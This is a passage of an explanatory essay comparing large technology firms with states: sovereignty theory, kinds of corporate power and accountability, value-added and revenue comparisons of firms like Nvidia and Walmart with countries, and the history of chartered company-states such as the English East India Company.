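# Technology Firms and the Power of States: Private Power Compared and How It Has Been Governed

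## What does it mean for a private company to hold state-like power?

Private companies have at various times collected taxes, run courts and raised armies, which most people now expect governments to do. Today the comparison between companies and governments usually concerns a small group of technology firms that run the large search engines, app stores, social networks and data centres, and more recently those that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Commentators often describe these firms as rivals to nation states, and they support the comparison with different kinds of facts. In *Between retreat and return*, Lucía Bosoer notes that early in 2026 investors valued Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet at $2.6 trillion or more each, and the most valuable of them at about $4.5 trillion. She adds that governments depend on the large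 technology firms for digital infrastructure, and that Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. Any one of these facts could be true of a firm without the others, so it helps to first identify what a state has that a company might also have.

### States and sovereigns

The usual starting point is *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), in which the German sociologist Max Weber defines a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Weber defined states by force because he thought they could not be defined by their aims. Many other organisations also run schools or deliver letters. Under his definition, people other than officials may use force, but only as far as the state permits, as a bank's armed guard does under a licence that the state can withdraw. A company with its own soldiers is therefore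 not a state if it needs someone else's permission to keep them.

International law uses different criteria. Under the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American governments, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A company's customers do not fit the idea of a permanent population well, since one person can be a customer of several companies at once.

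The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority is a right to command and be obeyed, which a mugger lacks even though he can force people to comply. Supremacy separates a sovereign from a police chief or a corporate executive, who give orders but answer to someone higher. People come under a sovereign's authority by living within its territory. Recognition by outsiders also matters because it protects a state from interference, much as a law against trespass protects a landowner. Under Article 3 of the Montevideo treaty, however, a state exists politically whether or not others recognise it. In sum, sovereignty is the recognised right to be the final authority over a territory or population. When the political scientist Ian Bremmer claims that technology firms hold a digital kind of sovereignty, he is relaxing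 the territorial requirement.

Someone can have most of a sovereign's powers without being sovereign. The French jurist Jean Bodin, who wrote the first extensive treatment of sovereignty in 1576, considered such a case. The dukes of Milan, Mantua, Ferrara and Savoy made laws, waged war, levied taxes and pardoned people condemned to death, so many jurists classed them as sovereign princes. Bodin disagreed because the dukes held their lands from the Holy Roman Empire, which meant that someone above them could command them and hear appeals against them.

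His distinction is useful for analysing companies because it separates what powers a body has from whose subordinate it is. *State-like power* is a private body's ability to do what states normally reserve to themselves, such as making binding rules, judging disputes, taxing or using force. A company can have a great deal of it and still rank below a government. Under the early modern arrangement of layered sovereignty, however, several bodies, including the English East India Company, shared ruling powers with no settled ranking among them.

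### Corporations and charters

A corporation is a legal entity, created under a state's law, that owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. In *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, the political theorist David Ciepley contrasts it with a traditional partnership. A partner who leaves takes a portion of the firm's assets, and a partner's personal creditors can pursue the firm's property. A shareholder who wants to leave a corporation has to find a buyer for the shares, so the corporation keeps its assets. The shareholder's creditors can seize those shares, but not the corporation's buildings or bank account.

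Most founders today create a corporation by registering it, but for centuries creating one required a charter, a grant from a monarch or legislature that established the company and listed its powers and privileges. Rulers gave charters for purposes they thought useful to the crown or the public, such as opening trade with distant lands or building infrastructure.

Ciepley argues from this history that a corporate board gets its authority from the charter, and therefore from the state. The authority cannot come from the shareholders, he argues, because the board is running the firm before it issues any shares. His earlier article, *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), called corporations "franchise governments" and proposed a separate legal category for them, neither public nor private. He is arguing against a school of lawyers and economists who treat shareholders as the owners and the firm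 as a product of private contract.

Ciepley seems right about who legally owns the assets, but this implies less about power than he suggests. Huge numbers of small corporations have the same legal form under the same statutes but no power over anyone except perhaps their staff, so the form cannot explain why a few corporations matter so much. His argument does establish that the state supplies part of what makes a large company possible and can change the terms on which it does so.

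### Four kinds of power

Coercion, the use or threat of force, is the kind of state-like power closest to Weber's definition. The history blog post *Fireside Friday* (2021) describes an ancient corporate example from the Roman Republic, which lacked the officials to tax its provinces and auctioned the job to companies of businessmen. The companies kept whatever they collected above their bid. The customs law for the province of Asia, on the west coast of modern Turkey, mentions more than thirty collection points. The staff at such posts included armed guards, and the companies could sometimes borrow troops.

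Rule-making is the ability to set terms that others must follow and to penalise those who do not. Apple decides what apps in its App Store may do, and removes those that break the rules. This power fits fairly well with Bodin's description of a magistrate, who could issue edicts that bound everyone under his jurisdiction, provided they did not conflict with the sovereign's law.

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing most of one's customers. Cloud computing, which means renting out computers in large data centres, is a plausible case. Bosoer puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 65% of the world market in 2024. That share is evidence of market power but not proof, since the three firms may still undercut one another.

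The fourth kind needs more explanation. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy who died in 1998, called it *structural power*. In a passage of her book *States and Markets* (1988) that Maria Gwynn, in *Susan Strange*, reproduces, it is "the power to decide how things shall be done". Strange set it against relational power, the ordinary sort, in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. With structural power A shapes the conditions in which B chooses, and may never need to give B an order. She traced it to four sources:

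- control over security, above all protection from violence;
- control over production, meaning what people make and how;
- control over credit;
- control over knowledge, beliefs and ideas, including who gets access to them.

One of her examples was the oil business of the 1950s and 1960s. The governments of oil-producing countries were free to refuse the big companies a concession, but the royalties on offer were so large compared with any other income they could expect that they had little real choice but to accept. Their position improved only once they had learned the business and built up their own funds.

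Cloud computing shows how structural power differs from market power. A provider uses market power when it doubles its prices, but it can use structural power without changing its prices, by deciding which chips and tools to offer and so what sort of AI system its customers can build.

Strange did not think only states could hold structural power. In *Strangely inspired*, Haggart and Germain (2025) want to revive her framework for the digital economy. They stress that Strange thought researchers should investigate who holds this power in each case and never assume the answer. They also acknowledge the framework's weaknesses. Strange never defined "structure", and Carla Norrlöf has complained that her benchmarks are imprecise and that she gives no compelling account of how the four structures interact.

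That vagueness is a problem for the comparison with states, because every large bank or employer shapes other people's options to some degree. If all of that counts, "state-like" just means "big". A claim of structural power is more useful when it specifies which people are affected, which option the company opened or closed to them, and what they would lose by going elsewhere.

Writers also disagree about whether structural power should count as state-like. *Fireside Friday* treats a company as state-like only if it takes over military, police or judicial functions, no matter how rich it is. On Strange's reading, a firm without force or courts might still govern much of other people's conduct. The same company can therefore count as state-like on one reading but not on the other.

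### A checklist of powers

Bodin thought that making law was the one true attribute of sovereignty and that the others followed from it: declaring war and peace, hearing final appeals, appointing the great officers, taxing, and fixing the value of the coinage. A checklist for companies can keep most of these powers, but it also needs territory and diplomacy from the Montevideo criteria and control of communications from Strange's fourth source of power. For each item, a company may have something that looks similar but amounts to much less.

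| Item | What a state has | What looks similar but is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Soldiers and police with legal power to detain or kill | Guards who work under a state's licence |
| Taxation | Payments that people owe whether or not they buy anything | A fee that people avoid by not buying |
| Law and courts | General rules with penalties, and a court of last appeal | Contract terms that an outside judge can strike down |
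| Money | A currency that people accept everywhere in the country | Vouchers that only the issuer accepts |
| Diplomacy | Envoys who negotiate treaties | Lobbying |
| Territory | Rule over everyone who lives inside a border | Ownership of land under another body's law |
| Control of communications | The ability to cut people off from one another | One newspaper or network among many |
| Difficulty of leaving | People must emigrate to get out | Customers can switch supplier cheaply |

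The difficulty of leaving affects how much all the other powers matter, though it is not itself a power. Bodin used it to tell a vassal from a subject. A vassal who was not also a subject could end his duties by giving up his fief, the land he held in return for service, but a subject could not get free of the prince without the prince's consent. The formal right to leave a company is seldom in doubt, but the difficulty of leaving varies. No law stops a hospital from dropping the firm that stores its patient records, but the right is of little use if the hospital cannot operate for a month while it moves them. *Infrastructural dependence* is the extreme case, in which people, firms or governments cannot function without a service that one company controls.

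### Who can inspect, overrule and remove

Under the fairly strict definition Grant and Keohane (2005) give in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, accountability means that some people have a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. All of this requires information. Accountability in their sense always operates after the fact, as impeachment does. Checks and balances, such as the American president's veto, instead prevent an action from going ahead until somebody else agrees.

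For a company the matter comes down to three questions. Who can inspect what it does? Who can overrule its decisions? Who can remove the people in charge? Take a trader whose account an online marketplace has closed. Can anyone outside the company see the rule and the evidence? Can anyone reopen the account against the company's wishes? And if the company does this to thousands of traders unfairly, can anyone replace the managers? (Overruling straddles Grant and Keohane's line, since a regulator may block a decision beforehand and a court may reverse it later. A person with a grievance has a use for both.)

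In his farewell speech to the House of Commons, the British Labour politician Tony Benn (2001, *Parliament must listen to the people outside*) listed five questions for any powerful person, giving Hitler, Stalin and Bill Gates as examples. The questions were what power they had, where they got it, in whose interests they used it, to whom they were accountable, and "how can we get rid of you?" He said that a people with no answer to the last question did not live in a democratic system.

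Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, separates internal from external accountability. Internal accountability runs to those who grant an organisation its power. At a company such as Microsoft, the chief executive answers to a board and the board answers to shareholders. External accountability runs to the people whom the organisation's actions affect, whether or not they ever gave it any power. His example is the World Bank, which answers to the rich governments that fund it and hardly at all to poor farmers in the countries where it lends. Customers and investors also discipline companies, and *The Concept of Accountability* counts this as a real form of accountability for performance, though not a democratic one. Calling a company "unaccountable" is therefore nearly always wrong, and it is better to ask, as Keohane does, "accountability to whom?"

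States are not fully accountable either. Keohane, thinking of the United States in Iraq, thought the most powerful states were virtually immune from external accountability whenever they refused it. Foreigners whom a government bombs cannot help vote it out, as its own citizens can. A fair comparison therefore measures companies against the accountability people ask of states, which is more than many states provide.

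### The argument in four premises

The case for treating technology firms as a problem of government, and not merely of competition, rests on four premises.

1. Some technology firms have reach comparable to a state's. "Reach" here takes in structural power and the items on the checklist as well as money.
2. These firms use that reach without the accountability people ask of states. The complaint is about external accountability, to users and to others whom the firms affect.
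3. Earlier societies brought private power of this kind under public rule. In the United States, for example, the historians Lamoreaux and Novak describe how lawmakers first wrote restrictions into the incorporation laws and later, as companies grew, turned to special commissions and tax policy.
4. Control over information makes the present case harder. People who wanted to restrain a railway could argue about it in newspapers that the railway did not run, whereas people who want to restrain a large platform may have to argue about it on the platform.

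Critics argue that technology companies' power is a problem because it combines reach with a lack of accountability. They point to history as evidence that governments have dealt with something similar before, but warn that the role of information may make the old remedies inadequate this time. An objection to the whole argument is that other firms, such as Walmart, are as large as the technology companies but draw much less concern.

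## How large are technology firms beside states?

The argument's first premise concerns reach, and the part of reach that people measure most often is money. The results vary enormously with the method. Early in 2026 investors valued the chip designer Nvidia at about $4.5 trillion, roughly the annual output of India or Japan. The value Nvidia itself produced in the year to January 2026 was about a thirtieth of that, closer to the output of Kenya or Slovakia.

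Writers compare companies with countries in four main ways. Three compare a company's sales, stock-market value or value added with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year. The fourth compares the company's revenue with the government's.

### Sales and double counting

Around 2000, a claim spread among critics of globalisation that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were companies and 49 were countries. Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh of the Institute for Policy Studies had reached this figure by ranking companies' sales alongside countries' GDP. De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, objected that sales and GDP measure different things. In their example, a steel company sells wire to a tyre company, which sells tyres to a car company, which sells cars to the public, so the value of the wire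 is counted in all three companies' sales but only once in GDP.

Suppose a steel company sells wire to a tyre maker for $1,000, the tyre maker sells tyres to a carmaker for $3,000, and the carmaker sells cars to the public for $50,000. The three companies' sales add up to $54,000, but the public has received only $50,000 worth of cars. The total counts the wire three times, because the prices of the tyres and the cars also include its cost. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If the steel company buys nothing, value added is $1,000 for steel, $2,000 for tyres and $47,000 for cars, which adds up to $50,000. A country's GDP is also a sum of value added.

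Ranking companies' sales against countries' GDP makes companies that buy and resell a lot of goods look larger than they are. A supermarket's sales include most of the output of the farms and factories that supply it, which GDP counts only once, under the farms and factories.

### Value added in 2000

De Grauwe and Camerman redid the ranking with value added, which they calculated as wages plus pre-tax profit plus depreciation (the yearly loss in value of buildings, machines and similar assets). This equals a firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms, since the rest of its sales revenue goes to workers, owners, lenders and taxes, or to replacing equipment.

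Few companies published enough data to calculate their value added. For five large industrial firms (General Motors, Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Shell and BP), it was between 23% and 28% of sales, so De Grauwe and Camerman applied 25% to every industrial company on *Fortune* magazine's list of the world's largest firms. They used 35% for service companies, although they found that the share varied more among them. By this estimate, 37 of the 100 largest economies in 2000 were firms, rather than 51, and only Wal-Mart, in 44th place, and Exxon, in 48th, made the top 50. The 50 largest firms together produced 4.5% as much as the 50 largest countries.

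The correction is right in principle, but the individual rankings are unreliable. Enron, the energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001, appears in 77th place with a value added of $25.2 billion, estimated as a quarter of its sales. This was a poor guide to what Enron produced, because it counted the full value of much of the energy it traded as sales. De Grauwe and Camerman also write that the American economy was 200 times the size of the biggest corporation, but their own table gives $9,883 billion for the United States and $67.7 billion for Wal-Mart, a ratio of about 146. The figure of 200 would fit a firm with a value added of about $50 billion, such as Exxon.

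Estimates of a company's size can differ by a third, so its exact rank means little. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency, published a second estimate the same year. Its *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002) also used value added and found 29 firms in the top 100. It put Exxon, the largest firm, at $63 billion, compared with De Grauwe and Camerman's $52.6 billion. For General Motors, UN News' *Nearly 30 transnational corporations richer than many nations, UN study finds* gives UNCTAD's figure as $56 billion, while De Grauwe and Camerman have $42 billion from the company's accounts and $46 billion in their ranking.

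The two studies also differ on the trend. De Grauwe and Camerman found that the sales of the 50 largest industrial firms grew slightly more slowly than world output between 1980 and 2000. UNCTAD found that the 100 largest multinationals' share of world GDP rose from 3.5% in 1990 to 4.3% in 2000, although the share of the top 50 fell slightly.

The economist John Quiggin accepts the correction but thinks it can go too far. In *Factoid watch*, he points out that many multinationals rely on "tied" subcontractors, and that purchases from these count towards sales but not towards value added. He would include these subcontractors for most purposes. This seems fair for measuring how much production a company directs, but not for measuring what it produces itself. A firm that closes its factories and orders the same goods from outside suppliers loses value added, but it may have nearly as much control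 over the work as before.

### Nvidia and Walmart today

Anyone can repeat the exercise roughly with current accounts. American companies seldom publish their total wage bill, but their accounts do set limits. Operating profit plus depreciation is a floor for value added because it leaves out wages altogether. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods sold, is a rough ceiling. It removes the largest purchases from other firms and leaves in smaller ones, such as advertising and electricity. (It can be slightly too low as a ceiling, because the cost of goods may include some of the firm's own wages.)

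Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026, and Walmart (2026) reported $713 billion for nearly the same period. Nvidia's sales have grown rapidly since then.

| Billion dollars | Walmart, year to January 2026 | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | Nvidia, year to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 713 | 216 | 362 |
| Floor for value added | 44 | 133 | about 240 |
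| Rough ceiling | 178 | 153 | about 270 |

The last column adds up four quarters, including those Nvidia reported for the three months to April and the six months to October. Nvidia's floor leaves out depreciation, which is small because the company owns few factories. Walmart's ceiling includes $6.8 billion of membership fees and other income.

Walmart's range is wide because wages make up so much of its value added. It employs about 2.1 million people. If we assume each costs $30,000 a year, wages add $63 billion to the floor, bringing it to about $107 billion. Nvidia's range is narrow because most of its value added is profit. On the January figures, the two firms were therefore broadly similar in size, although Walmart sold more than three times as much.

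Neither firm comes near the large countries in size. Kovalenko, in *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, reports International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections of $31.8 trillion for the United States, $5.3 trillion for Germany and about $320 billion for Kazakhstan, in 50th place. Based on their January accounts, both firms would rank outside the top 50, probably in the 60s or 70s. By October Nvidia had grown to about the size of Hungary or New Zealand. If it kept up the pace of its latest quarter for a full year, its value added would be between $310 billion and $350 billion, about the same as Kazakhstan's GDP. Even then the American economy would be more than 90 times as large. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126 trillion, and Nvidia's value added over the year to October was about 0.2% of that.

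In *Comparing Country and Company Size*, a ranking for 2025, the consultant Canback finds that Amazon had the highest value added of any American firm. If it were a country, it would rank 63rd, just below Ethiopia and Venezuela and just above Finland. Finland's economy is much larger than Ethiopia's at market exchange rates, so Canback has presumably adjusted GDP for local prices, which raises the figures for poor countries and pushes Amazon down the list.

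Walmart's accounts also show a problem with the ranking for 2000. De Grauwe and Camerman assumed that service companies' value added was 35% of sales. At that ratio, Walmart's value added would now be about $250 billion, but it cannot exceed the company's revenue minus the cost of goods, which is $178 billion, or about 25% of revenue. The 35% ratio is too high for a retailer because retailers buy in so much of what they sell. If Walmart's proportion was similar in 2000, it ranked 50th at best, and Exxon was the only firm safely in the top half of the table.

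### Stock-market value

Market capitalisation is the total price of a company's shares. It is a stock, measured at one moment, and it reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. GDP is a flow, the value of what a country produces in one year. Comparing them is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary.

Nvidia earned $120 billion after tax in the year to January 2026, so a value of $4.5 trillion was about 37 times its annual profit. Investors paid that much because they expected profits to grow, but expectations can fall even while output rises. *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) describes revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, twice the level of a year earlier, and a 28% fall in Nvidia's shares ahead of the announcement. A 28% fall from $4.5 trillion is about $1.3 trillion, as much as the Netherlands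 produces in a year, though no factory had closed and no customer had lost anything.

A company's market value is a poor measure of its size beside a country. In late 2025, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state's oil company, was worth roughly $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, less than Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon. Investors valued Nvidia at nearly three times as much as Aramco, even though Aramco sold more than twice as much. Market value does affect a company's power in one practical way, because a highly valued firm can pay for acquisitions and staff with its own shares.

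Popular histories often say that the Dutch East India Company, which the Dutch Republic chartered in 1602, was worth $7.9 trillion in today's money at its peak in 1637. They base this on a value of 78 million guilders, which makes each guilder worth about $100,000. At that rate, a skilled craftsman in the Republic, who earned roughly 300 guilders a year, would have made the equivalent of $30 million a year.

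The figure of 78 million guilders is also doubtful, at least for 1637. The company's first investors put in about 6.4 million guilders, so for it to be worth 78 million, its shares would have had to trade at twelve times their original price. They reached roughly that level around 1720, but in the late 1630s they seem to have traded at only two to four times the original.

Even if one accepts the figure of 78 million guilders, more sensible conversions give far smaller sums. That amount would have paid 260,000 craftsmen for a year, which at a modern wage of $60,000 comes to about $16 billion. Another method keeps the company's share of the Dutch economy constant. The Republic had a little under two million people. If each produced about 100 guilders' worth a year, which is a guess, the company was worth some 40% of annual output. The same share of the modern Netherlands' GDP is about $500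 billion. The two results differ widely because the Dutch economy has grown so much since, and there is no single correct exchange rate across four centuries, but neither is in the trillions. The company's armies and treaties are a much better reason to compare it with a state.

### Company revenue and government revenue

In *States versus Corporations*, Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk (2017) compare companies' revenue with government revenue, which comes mainly from taxes, rather than with GDP. They argue that comparing revenue with GDP involves double counting, and that a government controls only part of its country's GDP. They borrow the political economist Jeffrey Harrod's idea that a firm's revenue minus its profit resembles a government's budget. Using figures for 2016, they found 71 companies and 29 states in the top 100. States held the first nine places, but Walmart came tenth, ahead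 of Spain and Australia, and Apple ranked above Belgium and Mexico. Babic and colleagues call the measure a crude proxy for power.

Martins (2026), in *Top 100 Economies*, repeats the exercise with newer data and finds 67 companies and 33 states in the top 100. States take the first twelve places, followed by Walmart and Amazon. Walmart, Amazon and the Chinese electricity company State Grid have now passed $500 billion, partly because of inflation. Babic and colleagues had thought companies would struggle to reach that level in the foreseeable future.

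The two lists differ. Babic and colleagues put United States government revenue at $3.4 trillion and Martins puts it at $8.6 trillion, probably because only Martins includes states and cities. The company figures also go out of date quickly. Martins ranks Nvidia 99th, with revenue of $130 billion, but its revenue of $362 billion over the year to October 2026 would rank it 29th on the same list.

Comparing a firm's revenue with a government's revenue is fairer than comparing its sales with GDP, but a firm's revenue is still not much like a government's budget. Walmart spent $535 billion of its $713 billion in revenue on the goods it sold. If it stopped buying goods, it would soon have no revenue, whereas a government that cuts spending on roads still collects taxes. Governments also have commitments, such as pensions and interest on debt, but they can change the law to alter them or raise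 more money. Walmart's operating profit of $29.8 billion is closer to the amount its managers can redirect, and Spain's government collects more than twenty times that.

Many of the companies on these lists are owned by states. Of the 67 companies in Martins's ranking, 19 are Chinese, including State Grid, the national oil companies and the largest state banks. Counting state-owned companies as rivals to governments overstates private power.

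### Turnover at the top

De Grauwe and Camerman gave turnover as another reason not to worry about large firms. About half of the largest industrial firms in 1980 had dropped out of that group by 2000. A company that stays at the top for decades has time to build political connections, they argued, so rapid turnover should limit large firms' political power.

The two revenue rankings allow a rough update. Of the 71 companies on the 2017 list, 47 are still on the 2026 list, some under new names. General Electric, Boeing, AT&T and HP are among those that left. A few other departures, such as those of the privately held Cargill and Koch, probably come from differences in which firms the lists cover. Amazon rose from 73rd to 14th and Microsoft from 95th to 46th, while Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia appeared for the first time.

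Firms still change places in the rankings a good deal, but in these years the changes mostly moved the large American technology firms up. These changes are also weaker evidence about power than De Grauwe and Camerman suggest. A firm can fall in a revenue ranking because oil prices rise or it sells a division, without losing its hold on its customers. And if each new firm at the top has the same power as the one it replaced, the people subject to that power gain little from the change.

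### What size leaves out

De Grauwe and Camerman did not think that size determined power. In their paper, they cite Microsoft as a company that was taking a growing share of the software market in many countries. Much of the world's office work already ran on its software, but Microsoft was too small to appear in their list of the 100 largest economies.

They define economic power as the ability to charge more than the cost of producing one more unit, which depends on whether customers have good alternatives. Nvidia and Walmart had similar value added in the January accounts, but they look very different by this standard. Nvidia kept 71 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, and Walmart kept about 25. Nvidia's high margin is a reason to ask how easily its customers could buy elsewhere, which a ranking by size does not provide. The margin does not prove market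 power, since Nvidia also has to recover the $18.5 billion it spent on research that year. Walmart's place in all these rankings is also why critics of the argument ask what is special about technology firms.

Babic and colleagues propose studying relations between companies and states as well as their size. They argue that either side can dominate, depending on the case, and reject the common assumptions that companies are tools of their home governments and that global business now stands above governments. A state may use a company it owns to pursue its interests abroad, and a company may use one country's tax laws to escape another's. They want researchers to map who owns, funds and depends on whom, and to use that evidence to determine which side is more powerful. This takes more work than ranking revenues, but it reveals relations that the rankings leave out. In Martins's list, Saudi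 Aramco has more revenue than the Saudi government ($480 billion against $332 billion), yet the government owns more than four-fifths of Aramco's shares and can replace its board.

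## How did chartered companies gain the powers of states, and how did they lose them?

From 1600 onwards, European rulers chartered companies to trade in Asia, Africa and North America. These companies came closer to being states than any other private bodies, and historians call the most powerful of them *company-states*. They waged war, judged criminals, collected taxes and negotiated treaties, while also being owned by investors who expected dividends. The largest, the English East India Company, ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. Some writers now use that takeover as a model for restraining technology firms.

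### What the charters granted

Three of the best-known companies started with quite different powers.

| | Dutch East India Company | English East India Company | Hudson's Bay Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First charter | 1602, from the States General, the Dutch federal assembly | 1600, from Elizabeth I | 1670, from Charles II |
| Trade | Monopoly of Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for 21 years | Monopoly of English trade with the East Indies for 15 years | Permanent monopoly of English trade around Hudson Bay |
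| War and peace | Forts, soldiers, and treaties with Asian rulers in the name of the States General | Own warships and soldiers, and war or peace with non-Christians, from 1661 | Forts, warships, and war or peace with non-Christians |
| Law | Governors and judges | By-laws, with fines and imprisonment | Laws, and civil and criminal courts |
| Land | Forts and settlements | Bombay, from the late 1660s | Ownership of "Ruperts Land", the country around the bay |
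| Money | Not mentioned | Own coins, from 1677 | Not mentioned |

*A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009) shows that the charter placed the company under close supervision by the States General. The company's governors and judges in Asia swore loyalty to both the States General and the company, and the States General had to confirm their appointments. Fleet commanders reported to the States General when they came home. If the company's seventeen board members could not agree on an important matter, the States General decided it. In return, the state could not use the company's ships or guns without the company's consent.

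The English company began with less power than its Dutch rival. A summary of its 1600 charter on British History Online lists no power to make war. It includes the Crown's right to end the grant on two years' notice if it proved unprofitable to the realm. *The Rise of the Company-State* describes the lack of explicit war powers as a clear disadvantage against the Dutch. However, in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, the political scientist Swati Srivastava (2022) dates a limited right to wage war, with the Crown's ships, to 1600. Either way, the company gained its wider powers in later charters.

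The Hudson's Bay Company got the most generous terms. Its charter made it "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of a territory that covered more than a third of modern Canada, in exchange for two elks and two black beavers whenever the monarch visited. The company could arrest English people who came without permission and send them home. The grant excluded land that English subjects or other Christian rulers already held, but took no account of the Cree, Inuit and other peoples who lived there.

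All three charters placed the company below a sovereign, much like the dukes Bodin described. In practice the ranking was less clear, because the voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months each way and the companies also held grants from Asian rulers. Under layered sovereignty, people had to decide which authority came first only when two authorities disagreed.

### Why rulers gave these powers away

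A ruler who let a company raise an army could create a rival. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) argues that rulers who wanted overseas trade had few alternatives to chartering such companies. Most could barely govern their home territory. England had no permanent public debt until 1694, which made it hard for a monarch to pay for a distant fleet. A charter cost the treasury very little because investors paid for the ships, and the monopoly compensated them for the risk.

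Phillips and Sharman explain that permanent capital helped the companies do better than their competitors. Merchants had traditionally pooled money for one voyage and shared the proceeds when the ships came back, so a shipwreck or a fall in the price of pepper could ruin them. A company with permanent capital, which economists call "patient" capital, could absorb the loss of a voyage and wait for prices to recover. The Dutch company's capital was nearly permanent from the start, because its charter let investors withdraw only after ten years. The English company adopted permanent capital in 1657.

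Protection was another large cost, since pirates and local rulers preyed on merchant ships. Unarmed merchants had to pay others to defend them, but the companies kept their own soldiers and warships, which was cheaper and more reliable. They could also use these forces against competitors. Phillips and Sharman compare this arrangement to a protection racket. One early Dutch governor-general wrote that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained".

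Distance also made employees hard to control. The Portuguese crown, which ran its Asian trade directly, sent out officials for three-year terms with no stake in the profits, and many spent their terms diverting royal income to themselves. The English company let its employees buy shares and trade on their own account. The Hudson's Bay Company paid bonuses, searched its own supply ships and intercepted private letters. These measures reduced the losses from corruption but did not end it.

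The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy the model without giving up control, but investors stayed away. In France, nobles who owed fines could buy company shares instead of paying them, which suggests that few people wanted the shares. The Portuguese king threatened Jewish converts with the Inquisition if they did not invest in his Brazil Company.

These failures strengthen the argument because they let Phillips and Sharman compare companies that had real independence with companies that did not. But there are few cases, and the Dutch West India Company does not easily fit the argument. It had the same legal form as the Dutch East India Company but lost all its profits fighting Portugal for Brazil. Phillips and Sharman attribute this to its position in the Atlantic, where European states fought each other constantly. If they are right, the company-state worked well mainly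 in places that strong states could not yet reach.

### The conquest of Bengal

For its first century and a half, the English company was a minor power in India. The Mughal emperor ruled over 100 million people and had hundreds of thousands of cavalry. The company went to war with the empire in 1686 and lost. It went back to asking for trading rights, and in 1717 it obtained wide privileges in Bengal, one of the empire's richest provinces. Srivastava reports that a decade later Bengal's exports made up 70% of the company's trade.

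The empire was breaking up by then. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, a provincial governor who had become practically independent, seized the company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a company officer, recaptured it early in 1757 and defeated the nawab at the Battle of Plassey that June. He won more through conspiracy than through superior weapons. Gidney's *Book Review* notes that the nawab's general, Mir Jafar, betrayed him in a plot instigated by a family of Indian bankers. After another victory in 1764, the company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the emperor in 1765.

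The number of people the company now taxed is uncertain. Srivastava gives 10 million, but she also quotes Clive telling Parliament in 1769 that the company was sovereign over 20 million, with an army of 50,000 and an income of five to six million pounds a year. Clive had reasons to impress his audience, and nobody had taken a census. By 1803 the army had grown to about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of the British Army, according to the historian William Dalrymple. By then the company had nearly all the state powers on the checklist.

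A famine struck Bengal in 1770. In *The Corporation That Changed the World*, Robins (2012) puts the deaths at between one million and ten million, a wide range due mostly to poor records. Dalrymple estimates that perhaps a fifth of the province's people died. Indian rulers had commonly cut taxes or organised relief in bad years, but Gidney writes that the company kept collecting taxes to keep its share price high.

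The company did have internal accountability, since its shareholders met every quarter in London and could vote out the directors. But starving farmers in Bengal had no power over either group.

### From delegated privilege to claimed right

While the company was gaining territory, its directors may also have changed their minds about where their authority came from. Srivastava studied this using the records of all 16,740 meetings that the directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795. Because "sovereignty" was not yet a settled term, she looked mainly for claims about the company's rights. For 1750 to 1775, she also counted how often such claims were on the directors' agenda.

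The count rises around peace negotiations with the French and Dutch companies and again after the grant of the diwani, and it peaks in 1773, when Parliament was debating how to regulate the company. Srivastava concludes that the directors learned to think like sovereigns through war and diplomacy. To make peace with a rival, they had to say what belonged to them and why.

The language used to justify the company's powers also changed. In the 1680s the company sued Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had traded with Asia without its licence. It won, but the court based its judgment on the king's power over trade, war and peace. When the directors petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1772 they spoke only of rights. Clive's speech of 1769 did not mention the Crown as the source of the company's power. Hastings, who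 governed Bengal after him, said that the company's rights over one Indian territory came from Mughal law and custom, not from any British statute.

According to Srivastava, British politicians had tolerated the older ambiguity but could not accept a company that claimed sovereignty as its own. In the following years, they turned to Bodin's view, set out two centuries earlier, that a state can have only one final authority.

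The directors' language changed less neatly than this account suggests. A petition against a bill is a bargaining document, in which any company would claim to have rights. In 1772 the directors still based their case on the charter and "the Law of the Land". In another petition, from 1783, which Srivastava also quotes, they again appealed to "rights and privileges". Some of their boldest statements also predate the conquest of Bengal, such as their claim in 1689 that revenue "must make us a nation in India". The study does show that the directors in London, and not just adventurers like Clive, discussed the company as a political power. It is weaker evidence that they stopped believing their power came from the Crown.

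### How Parliament took the powers back

The government first demanded money. In 1767, after an argument about who owned Bengal's revenues, the company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, and the state left the question of ownership open. Within a few years the company could not pay, and in 1772 it asked for a loan. It had spent heavily on wars, smugglers had taken much of its tea trade in America, and its share price had collapsed.

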